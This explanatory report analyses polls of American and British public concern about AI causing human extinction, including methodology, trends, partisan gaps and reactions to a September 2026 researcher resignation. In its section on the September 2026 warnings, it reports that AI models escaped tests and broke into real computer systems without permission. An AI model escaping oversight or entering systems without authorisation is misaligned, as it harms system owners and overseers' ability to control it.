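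Even well-informed people use numbers in this way. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about extinction by AI and put the chance at about 15%. Morris (2023) writes in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but tend to overestimate its probability once somebody asks them to think about it.

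Neither of the public's estimates deserves much trust. People may have answered 2% simply because it sounds low, while 1 in 30 million implies extraordinary confidence that AI won't cause extinction. Someone who gave even a 1 in 10,000 chance to the view that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction would have to put the risk at 1 in 100,000 or more, which is at least 300 times higher than 1 in 30 million. But respondents put the risk of extinction by AI at about half the risk of extinction from any cause, or slightly less, whichever way the institute asked.

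Wording has less effect when people already know what they think. In the poll that asked for predictions about AI, Yahoo/YouGov also asked about the demolition of the East Wing of the White House, and showed a random half of the sample a quotation from President Trump supporting the demolition. Disapproval was 57% without the quotation and 59% with it, well within the margin of error. Most Americans have firm opinions about Trump, but few have had to estimate the probability of human extinction. Rethink Priorities warned that some answers about AI may be "pseudo-opinions", which people make up when a pollster asks.

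### One threat or several

When a pollster asks about AI alone, nothing in the question reminds people of other dangers. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) gave 1,128 American adults a list of possible causes of human extinction and let them choose up to three of the most likely. They most often chose nuclear war (55%), followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%), an asteroid or meteor (22%) and robots or AI (16%). Two months later, 53% of Yahoo/YouGov's sample said AI was likely to destroy humanity.

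Both results can be accurate because the questions measure different things. Someone who thinks AI is fairly likely to cause extinction may leave it out because they think three other causes are more likely. Someone who thinks every listed cause is very unlikely can still choose AI. A list therefore shows which dangers people put first, but not how likely they think each one is.

The number of choices also matters. Rethink Priorities let people pick only one cause, and 4% picked AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war and 8% for a pandemic. Many more people could have considered AI the second most likely cause, but the question didn't record second choices. YouGov's figure for AI in 2025 was 16%, but this is poor evidence that fear has grown since the 2023 Rethink Priorities poll, because YouGov allowed three choices and offered a different list.

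AI's rank varies less than the percentages. In both polls, nuclear war ranked first and AI ranked below an asteroid. The same was true in the 2023 YouGov survey, which asked people to rate each cause separately. The ranking is more useful than the 53% figure to a politician judging whether voters will put AI ahead of other dangers.

### Who answers the poll

YouGov recruits from an opt-in panel, whose members have volunteered to take surveys. It selects a sample that resembles the population, then gives more weight to answers from people in under-represented groups. In the August 2025 poll, it weighted answers by age, race, education, past vote and several other traits. The weights ranged from 0.05 to 5.1, so the most heavily weighted answer counted about a hundred times as much as the least heavily weighted one.

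For a probability sample, the pollster chooses people at random from the population. The Project Liberty Institute/SSRS (2025) poll on AI used a panel that SSRS had recruited mainly by picking home addresses at random. From October 2016 to June 2024, Pew Research Center (2025) ran its panel surveys entirely online and gave tablets and data plans to people without internet at home so that they could take part. Random selection prevents people from selecting themselves, but it does not remove every bias, because many of those invited refuse.

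The margin of error describes the luck of the draw. At the usual 95% level of confidence, about 95 of every 100 random samples would give a result within that margin of what the pollster would get by asking everyone. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a result near 50%, the margin is about

0.98 ÷ √*n*

For 1,128 people, the simple margin of error is 0.98 ÷ √1,128, or 2.9 points, but YouGov reported 3.8. YouGov's margin is larger because it weighted respondents unevenly, which makes the result depend more on fewer people. The weights had a mean of one and a standard deviation of 0.851, so the standard adjustment divides the sample size by 1 + 0.851². This makes the poll only as precise as one with 654 equally weighted people, and 0.98 ÷ √654 is 3.8 points. Pew's margin, with 5,023 respondents, was 1.6 points.

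The simple formula gives a margin of error of 0.7 points for YouGov's 20,810 respondents in 2023. Such a large sample measured very precisely how Americans would answer that question, but it could not make the meaning of "concerned" any clearer. The margin of error excludes the effects of wording, inattentive respondents and differences between people who do and don't join panels.

Errors other than sampling error can be large. Monmouth and Rethink Priorities used very similar wording to ask whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Monmouth found 55% in favour and 41% against, while Rethink Priorities estimated 70% and 21%. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a 15-point difference in support between polls of that size. Opinion may have moved in the three months between them, or the polls may have surveyed different kinds of people.

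Rethink Priorities recruited its respondents through Prolific, an online platform. It modelled how their answers varied with traits such as age, education, income and party, then used the known mix of those traits in the population to estimate the national result. This method fails if people who enjoy online surveys are more relaxed about technology than others with the same traits, and the adjustment would not reveal that difference. Rethink Priorities did find that people who rarely use the internet tended to be more concerned about AI, but it had no data on the about 7% of American adults who never use it.

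### Checking a headline figure

Readers can check a headline saying that most Americans expect AI to destroy humanity against the pollster's topline, which lists its questions and results. In Yahoo/YouGov's topline, the 53% who called this outcome likely mostly chose "somewhat likely", and only 20% chose "very likely". Respondents gave no date or probability. The margin of error is 3.1 points, so the true share may not be a majority.

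Before Yahoo/YouGov's respondents reached the question about AI destroying humanity, they had answered at least a dozen others about AI, including one on whether they could ever have a romantic relationship with a chatbot. Those earlier questions may also have made some people more pessimistic about AI, though nobody tested this.

A poll result is more trustworthy if another pollster gets a similar result with different wording. In 2023, YouGov asked about a proposed pause on some AI research in three ways, and found 58–61% in favour and 19–23% against. One version mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for the pause. Rethink Priorities wrote only that "some" had signed, and added that other technology leaders disagreed. It found 51% in favour and 25% against. The exact level of support is uncertain, but in every version at least twice as many people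 favoured a pause as opposed it.

Comparisons over time need the most care. If a pollster has changed the question, the answer options or the way it recruits people, reported concern may rise even if public opinion hasn't changed.

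## Public concern before September 2026

Few polls can show whether the public is growing more worried about AI. Long-run, comparable opinion data are rare because most surveys cover a single moment, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026). Surveys about AGI are rarer still. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found AGI "almost absent" from the empirical ones. The best evidence of change therefore comes from questions about "AI", which many respondents may take to mean chatbots.

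The two most relevant survey series are American. Pew Research Center asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned. YouGov asks how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth.

| Date of survey | More concerned than excited (Pew) | Very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race (YouGov) |
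|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | |
| December 2022 | 38% | |
| April 2023 | | 46% (in each of two polls) |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | |
| August 2024 | 51% | |
| November–December 2024 | | 36% |
| March 2025 | | 37% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | | 45% |
| June 2026 | 52% | |

### What the two series show

The share of Americans who told Pew they were mainly concerned rose by 14 points in less than eight months and then stayed almost level for three years. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than two weeks before the December 2022 survey began, so the rise came while Americans were first getting to know it. A change of wording can't explain the rise. According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), only the 2021 question began with a description of AI programs, and concern went up after that description was gone. Most of the increase seems to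 have come from people with mixed feelings, since the share who felt equally concerned and excited fell from 46% to 36%, while the share who were mainly excited fell from 15% to 10%.

Pew measures the balance between concern and excitement, so worry could still be growing even when the results in this series stay level. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is far more concerned now would give the same answer both times.

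Responses to other repeated questions did become more negative after 2024. YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans expecting AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. It was 46% in YouGov's *Survey* (2026), conducted from 31 March to 2 April. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll from March, found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% eleven months earlier. The share expecting more good than harm fell from 38% to 34%, and the share with no opinion fell by seven points. Many people who had no view of AI in 2025 seem to have formed an unfavourable one.

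Fear of extinction followed a different path. It fell by about ten points between spring 2023 and late 2024, when, as MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports, YouGov found 36% concerned. By spring 2026 it was back near its starting point. Some of these movements are close to the limit of what polls of this size can detect. If each of two polls has a margin of error of 4 points, the margin for the difference between them is

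√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points

The fall from 46% to 36% is well outside that margin, and the rise from 37% to 43% is barely outside it. The rise from 43% to 45% could easily be due to chance.

AI improved greatly between 2023 and 2026, yet about the same share of Americans feared that it would end the human race. Their concern may have depended more on the news than on what AI could do. YouGov ran both of its 2023 polls within weeks of the open letter in which technology leaders called for a pause in AI research. It mentioned the letter's warning of "profound risks" before the extinction question in the first poll and after it in the second, and still found 46% concerned. The order of the questions doesn't seem to have raised the figure, but news coverage of the letter could have.

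### How extinction ranks among fears of AI

In its spring 2026 survey, YouGov also asked about 15 other possible effects of AI, showing each person ten chosen at random. The table lists ten of the 15, followed by the extinction question, which YouGov asked everyone at the end.

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes (misleading fake video and audio) | 63% | 81% |
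| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% | 80% |
| Political propaganda | 56% | 74% |
| Loss of privacy | 54% | 81% |
| Manipulation of human behaviour | 53% | 80% |
| Loss of human creativity and drive | 50% | 78% |
| Dependence on technology | 49% | 77% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | 76% |
| Harmful weapons | 44% | 72% |
| Reinforcement of society's biases | 37% | 65% |
| End of the human race | 18% | 45% |

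Extinction came 20 points below the least feared of the other 15 outcomes. None of the others would be nearly as bad, so people can't have answered mainly according to how bad each outcome would be. They seem to have given more weight to how likely or how close it was. Deepfakes, for example, already exist, and most people have probably seen one.

The survey item closest to loss of control, a decline of human oversight in decision-making, ranked second for strong concern, at 57%. But that item would cover a bank that lets software refuse loans as well as a machine that nobody can switch off, so the figure can't be read as fear of an existential catastrophe.

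Two other surveys published in 2026 covered many possible harms but not extinction. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two waves of a survey that used a probability sample. Respondents said how they expected AI to affect 13 areas of life over ten years. They most often expected harm to personal privacy (69%), children's safety online (61%), jobs (58%) and the accuracy of news and information online (51%). Medical research was the only area where more people expected benefit (57%) than harm (16%).

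Privacy ranked above jobs in both the YouGov and Annenberg surveys. Misinformation ranked first in the YouGov survey but below jobs in the Annenberg survey, perhaps because YouGov's word "deepfakes" is more vivid than Annenberg's "accuracy".

Worries about what AI will do to human beings themselves also rank high in polls. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults, conducted in October 2025 and published in June 2026. About 70% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 64% agreed that it would make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not. People's tendency to agree with survey statements may have raised these figures somewhat. In the same list, 66% agreed that AI would allow humanity to push beyond its current limits.

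Fear about jobs was growing, though it did not rank first in any of these surveys. Pew Research Center found that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In Quinnipiac University's polling, the share who thought AI would reduce job opportunities rose more steeply, from 56% to 70% in eleven months.

Workers were much less worried about their own jobs, and polls differ on whether that worry was growing. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of employed people concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. In YouGov's polls, the share of employed people concerned about losing their job or having their hours or pay cut was 35% in both July 2023 and June 2025, and 36% in spring 2026.

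### Who was more concerned

The steady totals conceal large changes by age. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks down its main question by age group:

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% |

Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among the youngest adults and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. The youngest adults were clearly the least worried group in 2023, but no longer were by 2026.

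Young Americans became more uneasy about AI in general but less afraid that it would kill everyone. In April 2023, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. In spring 2026 the figures were 43% and 44%. The 2026 sample included only 283 people under 30, but a fall of 17 points is too large to put down to chance. Worry about jobs may partly explain the growing general unease. In Pew's surveys, the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

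Women were more worried than men about AI in general. In Quinnipiac's poll, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned, and Eom and colleagues found a smaller gap, with 51% of women and 45% of men calling AI very or extremely risky for society. Women and men were almost equally concerned about extinction in spring 2026, at 46% and 45%.

The gap between Democrats and Republicans depends on the poll. Quinnipiac found that 49% of Democrats were very concerned about AI, compared with 28% of Republicans. Including people who were somewhat concerned raises the figures to 89% and 78%, so the parties differed more in how strongly they felt than in whether they were worried. Eom and colleagues found almost no difference in how risky Democrats and Republicans thought AI was for society. In YouGov's 2026 survey, 52% of Democrats, 48% of Republicans and 38% of independents were concerned about extinction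 from AI.

In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy AI users thought AI would have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike it may avoid it. But people more familiar with AI have also been more concerned about extinction. In April 2023, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about it, compared with 37% of those who never did. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, 13 points above the average. Age may account for some of the 2023 gap if frequent users were mostly young. People who know AI well may also be more willing to believe that it could become very powerful, for good or ill.

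None of these traits predicts a person's answer well. One way to measure this is to ask how much of the variation between people lies between groups and how much lies within them. If *p* is the overall share giving an answer, then

share explained = variance of the group averages ÷ *p*(1 − *p*)

Age, sex and use of AI are each poor predictors of whether someone is worried about AI, though the gaps between groups are large enough that they can matter in an election. In Annenberg's summer survey, a negative impact was expected by 29% of heavy users (about 34% of people), 40% of light users (45%) and 54% of non-users (21%). The variance between these groups is about 0.0082. Since 39% of the whole sample expected a negative impact, AI use explains 0.0082 ÷ (0.39 × 0.61), or about 3%, of the variation in that expectation. The gap between men and women in Quinnipiac's poll explains about 1.5% of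 the variation in who was very concerned. Even the 30-point age gap of 2023 would have explained only about 9% if half the population had been under 30 and the other half 65 or over.

### Outside the United States

In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of British adults were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, including 29% who were very concerned. That is 30 points higher than YouGov's 2026 figure for Americans, but the difference could come entirely from the wording of the questions. YouGov asks Americans about "the end of the human race", while a "threat to humanity" might be mass unemployment or the collapse of trust in news.

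Surveys that ask the same question in many countries avoid this problem, apart from differences in translation. Ipsos, a polling company, asks people in 32 countries whether products and services using AI make them nervous. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 62% of Britons were nervous, against an average of 50%, and that only 29% were excited. Britain therefore seems unusually wary. However, the question does not measure fear of AGI, since a person might be nervous about a chatbot that handles their bank account.

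There is less evidence about Asia. Of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, 28% covered the United States, 8% covered China, and about 6% each covered Japan and India. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that people in Asia and Latin America are on average more likely to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI, while Europeans and North Americans are more likely to be nervous about it. However, individual countries may differ widely from their regional average, and people who are optimistic about AI products may still fear a catastrophe.

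The fear of AI that kills without human control appears in China as well as in the West. In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries for *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026). The countries included China, Taiwan, Britain and the US, but not India or Japan. The researchers described six military uses of AI, which differed in whether the AI helped to kill and in how much people controlled it. In every country, support was lowest for AI that uses lethal force without human control.

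People who worry about AI do not necessarily oppose its use. In the same survey, people who saw greater risks in AI were more willing to let armed forces use it. Jungherr and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that some of these people may regard military AI as a strategic necessity. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may want their own country to have it before a rival does.

### Salience

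Salience is how important people consider an issue compared with other issues. It matters to politicians because voters can hold an opinion for years without letting it affect their vote. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), published in the American magazine *The Argument*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted from 29 May to 3 June 2026. About 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not include AI in their top two.

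Believing that AI would probably wipe out humanity seems to have made hardly any difference to whether a voter treated it as a leading issue. Among the 27% of voters who thought extinction likely, about 7% put AI in their top two issues (about 2% of all voters), compared with about 5% of the remaining voters (about 4% of all voters). The 7% and 5% are rough because they were calculated from rounded figures.

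Some of these voters may have said "likely" without much thought, and others may have been thinking of a distant future. They could also choose only two issues, so AI could have been third on many people's lists, and somebody who worries that AI will take their job might have chosen the economy instead.

Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI's effects in their own lives. Other surveys fit this explanation. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 61% thought AI would affect society a lot, but only 19% thought it would affect their own life a lot. Eom and colleagues found that 49% considered AI very or extremely risky for society and 24% for themselves.

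Public opinion can change quickly once AI has a visible local effect, as it did with data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to building new data centres nearby rose from 49% in February and March 2026 to 61% in June and July. Opposition rose by about as much among the more than 1,200 people who answered both surveys, so a different mix of respondents can't explain the change. The share expecting AI to harm the country did not change significantly over the same months. When Quinnipiac asked opponents of a local data centre for their reasons in March, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use.

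Although AI was a low-salience issue, 75% of respondents in YouGov's survey wanted more regulation of it, and 68% in Annenberg's summer survey thought the government had done too little. A politician who proposed stricter rules in the summer of 2026 could have expected most voters to approve but few to choose a candidate because of it. Jain warned that this could change suddenly if a danger became real, and gave abortion as a precedent. Polls before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022 had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but not how badly it would damage the Republicans.

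## The warnings of September 2026 and their effect on public opinion

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that some of their models had escaped from a test and entered real computer systems without permission. The announcements came about a week apart, and both companies paused some of their tests while they added safeguards, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The fear that AI might escape human control was therefore already in the news when an Anthropic researcher resigned in September and accused the industry of risking everyone's life.

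### The resignation and the replies

On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X. Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He considered their safety work inadequate under the pressure of competition but, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he did not call it fake. He believed that researchers saw the danger but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped, and he thought private companies should not be making that decision alone.

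Within hours, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Coxon and Hubinger were talking about different periods. Coxon had written that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", or by about 2030, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger's ten years run to 2036. His figure is a personal estimate that he did not derive from any measurement.

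In a thread reproduced by The Code, Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, also wrote that developers can nudge an AI towards better behaviour but cannot robustly align it. He said the plan, "insofar as there is a plan", was to make AIs good enough at alignment to align their successors better than people can align today's models. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, expected humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment became more robust, and said that most people could then die.

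Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September calling for the industry to pace itself, and told CNN the next day, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." They disagreed about the remedy. Coxon had written that a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, but Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. The blogger paddo (2026) concludes in *I Agree With Jacob* that their real dispute was over who should be in charge of the technology.

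Coxon's first post had more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and paddo put the figure at 169 million by 13 September. When Jan Leike left OpenAI over safety in 2024, his announcement got about 6 million. A view only means the post appeared on a screen, so these figures do not show how many people read or believed it. Paddo attributes the difference in views to the replies, since safety researchers had been resigning with similar warnings for two years. That is plausible, because a former employee may have a grievance, while Hubinger still worked for the company whose lack of a plan he was describing.

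Politicians reacted quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. President Trump dismissed the warnings and argued that slowing down would help China. The journalist Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had left out the most important thing for ordinary readers, which was what to do about the warnings.

### The charge of marketing

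Anthropic was weeks from going public at a valuation that Axios put at up to $2 trillion. Many people therefore took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or a deliberate use of fear to make the company's product seem powerful. Sceptics also noticed that the *Wall Street Journal* had published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before the thread appeared. Paddo replies that this was an ordinary press embargo of the kind anyone leaving with a message might arrange.

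Coxon denied that the warning was a marketing stunt, and his conduct supports him. He left before his first shares in Anthropic had vested, according to paddo, and the ban he suggested would have hurt the company's business. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan would also be odd marketing. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that his warning could complicate the share sale.

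David Krueger, an AI researcher, had already answered the same charge in testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, recorded on openparliament.ca. He acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, but said that researchers had been worried about extinction for decades before Anthropic or OpenAI existed.

The warnings did not necessarily harm Anthropic. *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) found that talk of extinction did not trouble investors. Anthropic's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, 2026). The share sale still went ahead in November and raised $81.3 billion, and the shares ended their first day 17% above the offer price (Direct Message News, *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to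 humanity*, 2026). Securities law requires companies to tell investors what could go wrong, so the warning in the prospectus was not an advertisement. But a sincere warning can still help to sell shares, because a technology powerful enough to be dangerous may also be very profitable.

Some critics thought Coxon was sincere but wrong. The security researcher Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called the claim "absolutely preposterous" and blamed it on the atmosphere inside the AI companies. The computer scientist Cal Newport recalled a former OpenAI engineer who had been certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was months away. These critics thought Coxon believed too much of what he heard at work, so they disagreed with those who suspected marketing and thought he did not mean what he wrote.

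In a Politico poll taken the following week, about half of Americans said that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, while 26% thought the leaders were trying to make their products seem more powerful or important.

### Did concern rise?

Pollsters had not previously asked most of the questions that produced headlines in September 2026, so the answers cannot show whether concern had risen.

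The clearest rise is in a question that YouGov has asked since 2023, on concern about AI causing the end of humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. If liberals make up about a quarter of American adults, a rise of 19 points among them alone would add

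0.25 × 19 ≈ 5 points

to the national figure. The comparison covers three years, so it cannot show how much of the rise came after Coxon's post. National concern had been about the same in spring 2026 as in 2023, which hints that some of it was recent, but chance could easily hide a change of 5 points between two polls of ordinary size.

In a Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, compared with 55% when the university asked the same question in March. The share expecting more good than harm was 34% both times. The warnings do not seem to have turned people against AI in general. Fear of extinction could still have grown, because someone can come to believe that AI might kill everyone in ten years and still find it useful for writing emails.

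YouGov described concern about AI as growing in both the United States and Britain. It titled its write-up of a poll taken on 18–21 September *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), and in the week of the warnings it published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

The new questions measure opinion at one moment. Public First polled 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September, asking how great a risk there was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called the risk "almost certain", 20% called it significant and 26% moderate. These total 63%, but a "moderate" risk could mean anything from one in a thousand to one in three.

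The poll's stated margin of error, 2.2 points, is probably too small, because it matches what the simple formula gives for 2,064 people with no allowance for weighting. Later that month, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC surveyed slightly more people, 2,140, from a panel recruited by random selection and reported a margin of 2.9 points.

Quinnipiac's headline figure was higher than Politico's. It found 73% concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", including 38% who were very concerned. YouGov had found 45% concerned in the spring, but the difference is not a reliable measure of how opinion changed, because the two polls asked different questions. YouGov asks about the possibility that AI *will* cause the end of the human race. "Could potentially threaten" is a much weaker claim, and a person can be concerned about a threat that they expect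 humanity to survive.

Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose AI agents. Coxon and Hubinger had warned mainly about AI that nobody can control, so most of the public ranked the dangers differently. But the question measured only which danger worried people more, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans did worry about AI models harming people on their own initiative. The two dangers also overlap, because a terrorist who used AI to design a pandemic could cause an existential catastrophe too.

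It is hard to tell how much of this concern came from the warnings. The summer's break-ins had come only weeks before, and Quinnipiac presented its poll as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". Every one of these samples mixes people who read Coxon's argument with people who only heard that an AI had hacked a company. To measure the argument's effect, a pollster would have to show it to a randomly chosen half of the respondents and compare their answers with the other half's.

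The closest comparison is YouGov's pair of polls from April 2023, in which mentioning the open letter before the extinction question made no visible difference to the answers. But many respondents had probably already heard of the letter, and they read only a sentence or two about it. A longer argument, or one from a company's own head of alignment science, might have a larger effect.

### The gap between left and right

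In 2023 conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to fear that AI would end humanity. By September 2026 liberals were 17 points more likely to fear it. Conservatives' views had hardly changed, so almost all of the gap came from rising fear among liberals.

Researchers had recently thought AI was an exception to America's political divisions. Matt Levendusky of the Annenberg Public Policy Center said of its early 2026 survey that the "relative lack of partisan polarization on AI" was striking when the parties disagreed about almost everything else. Democrats and Republicans already differed slightly on extinction, however. In March, YouGov asked whether people were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, without naming AI, and 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans said they were. When it asked about AI by name a few weeks later, the gap was only four points.

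The size of the gap in September depended on the question:

| Question, September 2026 | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | About 75% | About 50% |
| AI should be paused because it is good enough (Politico) | 58% | 44% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (Politico) | 70% | 60% |

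The first row does not prove a sudden split, because it counts only the most worried answer. In March, Quinnipiac had already found a gap nearly as large, 21 points, in the share who were very concerned about AI. On the question closest to Coxon's warning, whether AI might destroy humanity, voters for the two 2024 candidates were only ten points apart. The YouGov comparison of liberals and conservatives probably also exaggerates the difference between the parties, since many Democrats and Republicans call themselves moderate.

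The most obvious explanation for the wider gap is that Trump dismissed the warnings, which gave his supporters a reason to doubt them and his opponents a reason to take them seriously. The parties' priorities may also matter. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Republicans in the AP-NORC poll were more likely than Democrats to think it highly important to grow the economy and compete with countries such as China. People with those priorities have more to lose from a slowdown and may be less willing to call the risks "very serious".

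Despite Trump's position, 60% of his voters saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Most Republicans and most Democrats in the AP-NORC poll agreed that the government should keep AI under human control.

### Slowing down and stopping

Americans wanted to restrain AI more than they wanted to halt it. Support was greatest for measures that sound cautious and cost the respondent little:

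| What respondents favoured | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% | Quinnipiac |
| Pausing AI because it is already good enough | 48% | Politico |
| Either stopping or slowing down | 77% | Quinnipiac |
| Government action to keep AI under human control, as an extremely or very important aim | About 80% | AP-NORC |
| Independent safety standards, even if they slow AI down | 86% | Quinnipiac |

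More people want at least a slowdown in AI development than want a stop, partly because anyone who wants AI companies to stop must also think they are going too fast. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30% chose stopping and 47% chose slowing down. The 77% who wanted at least a slowdown therefore include the 30% who wanted a stop.

Politico left out the middle option of slowing down and asked respondents to choose between a pause and continued development for the sake of AI's benefits. The pause drew 48% and continued development 31%. If Quinnipiac's respondents had answered Politico's question in the same proportions, and all of the 30% who wanted to stop had chosen the pause, the other 18 points would have had to come mostly from the 47% who wanted to slow down. Fewer than four in ten of that group would have supported a pause, and the rest would have chosen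 continued development or neither option. Majority support for slowing AI therefore does not mean that most Americans would accept a ban.

When pollsters ask about each policy separately, people can support both. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that nearly three-quarters of Americans favoured slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds favoured an immediate pause until AI is proved safe. These figures add up to almost 140%, so more than a third of the sample must have supported both. The survey took place a year before Coxon's resignation, so his warning cannot have created the demand for a slowdown.

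People also have reasons to want AI to continue. CBS found that Americans were optimistic about what it could do for science, although pessimism outweighed optimism overall. Its headline result was that they wanted to slow development, not stop it. A slowdown seems to offer the benefits later and more safely, while a complete stop could mean losing them. People with very different plans can also agree to "slow down", because it can mean anything from a few extra weeks of testing to a delay of many years.

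The broadest poll questions are the least informative about policy. Coxon, Amodei and most AI companies all want to keep AI under human control, but they disagree about how to do it. Quinnipiac's question on safety standards is more useful because it mentioned a drawback, slower development, and only 9% were opposed. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that in the same poll, 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of AI innovation and 14% chose the reverse. But neither question mentioned China. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of Americans considered competition with China highly important, so an opponent of regulation who raised it could probably win over some of the 86%.

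Quinnipiac found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% trusted them a lot. This helps to explain how the public could believe Amodei's warnings and still want someone other than AI companies to set the rules.

### After September

The main polls all came out within a month of Coxon's resignation, so they cannot show whether the fear lasted. The best precedent suggests that it might not, since the fear of extinction that YouGov measured after the 2023 open letter had fallen by ten points by late 2024. But 2026 could be different, because the warnings now come from people who run AI companies and because models have broken into other organisations' computers. If more break-ins occur, concern may persist without any new argument.

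The midterm elections followed in early November. Fear of AI can move votes from one party to the other only if voters care enough about it and think one party would handle it better. Jain reported that in June only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. The warnings may have raised that figure, but neither party had much of an advantage on the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, nearly two in ten trusted both equally, and the rest were split between Democrats and Republicans.

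Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to deal with AI. Trump was more politically vulnerable on the issue, since 67% of Americans disapproved of his handling of it, though many of them would have disapproved of him anyway.

Fear of extinction is therefore unlikely to have decided many races. Ortutay and Sanders write that data centres, by contrast, had become prominent in major contests by early October. A candidate can promise to block a building or lower electricity bills, and voters can check whether it happens. Campaigning on a 10% chance of human extinction is much harder when neither party has persuaded people that it knows what to do.

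## What AI researchers say when surveyed

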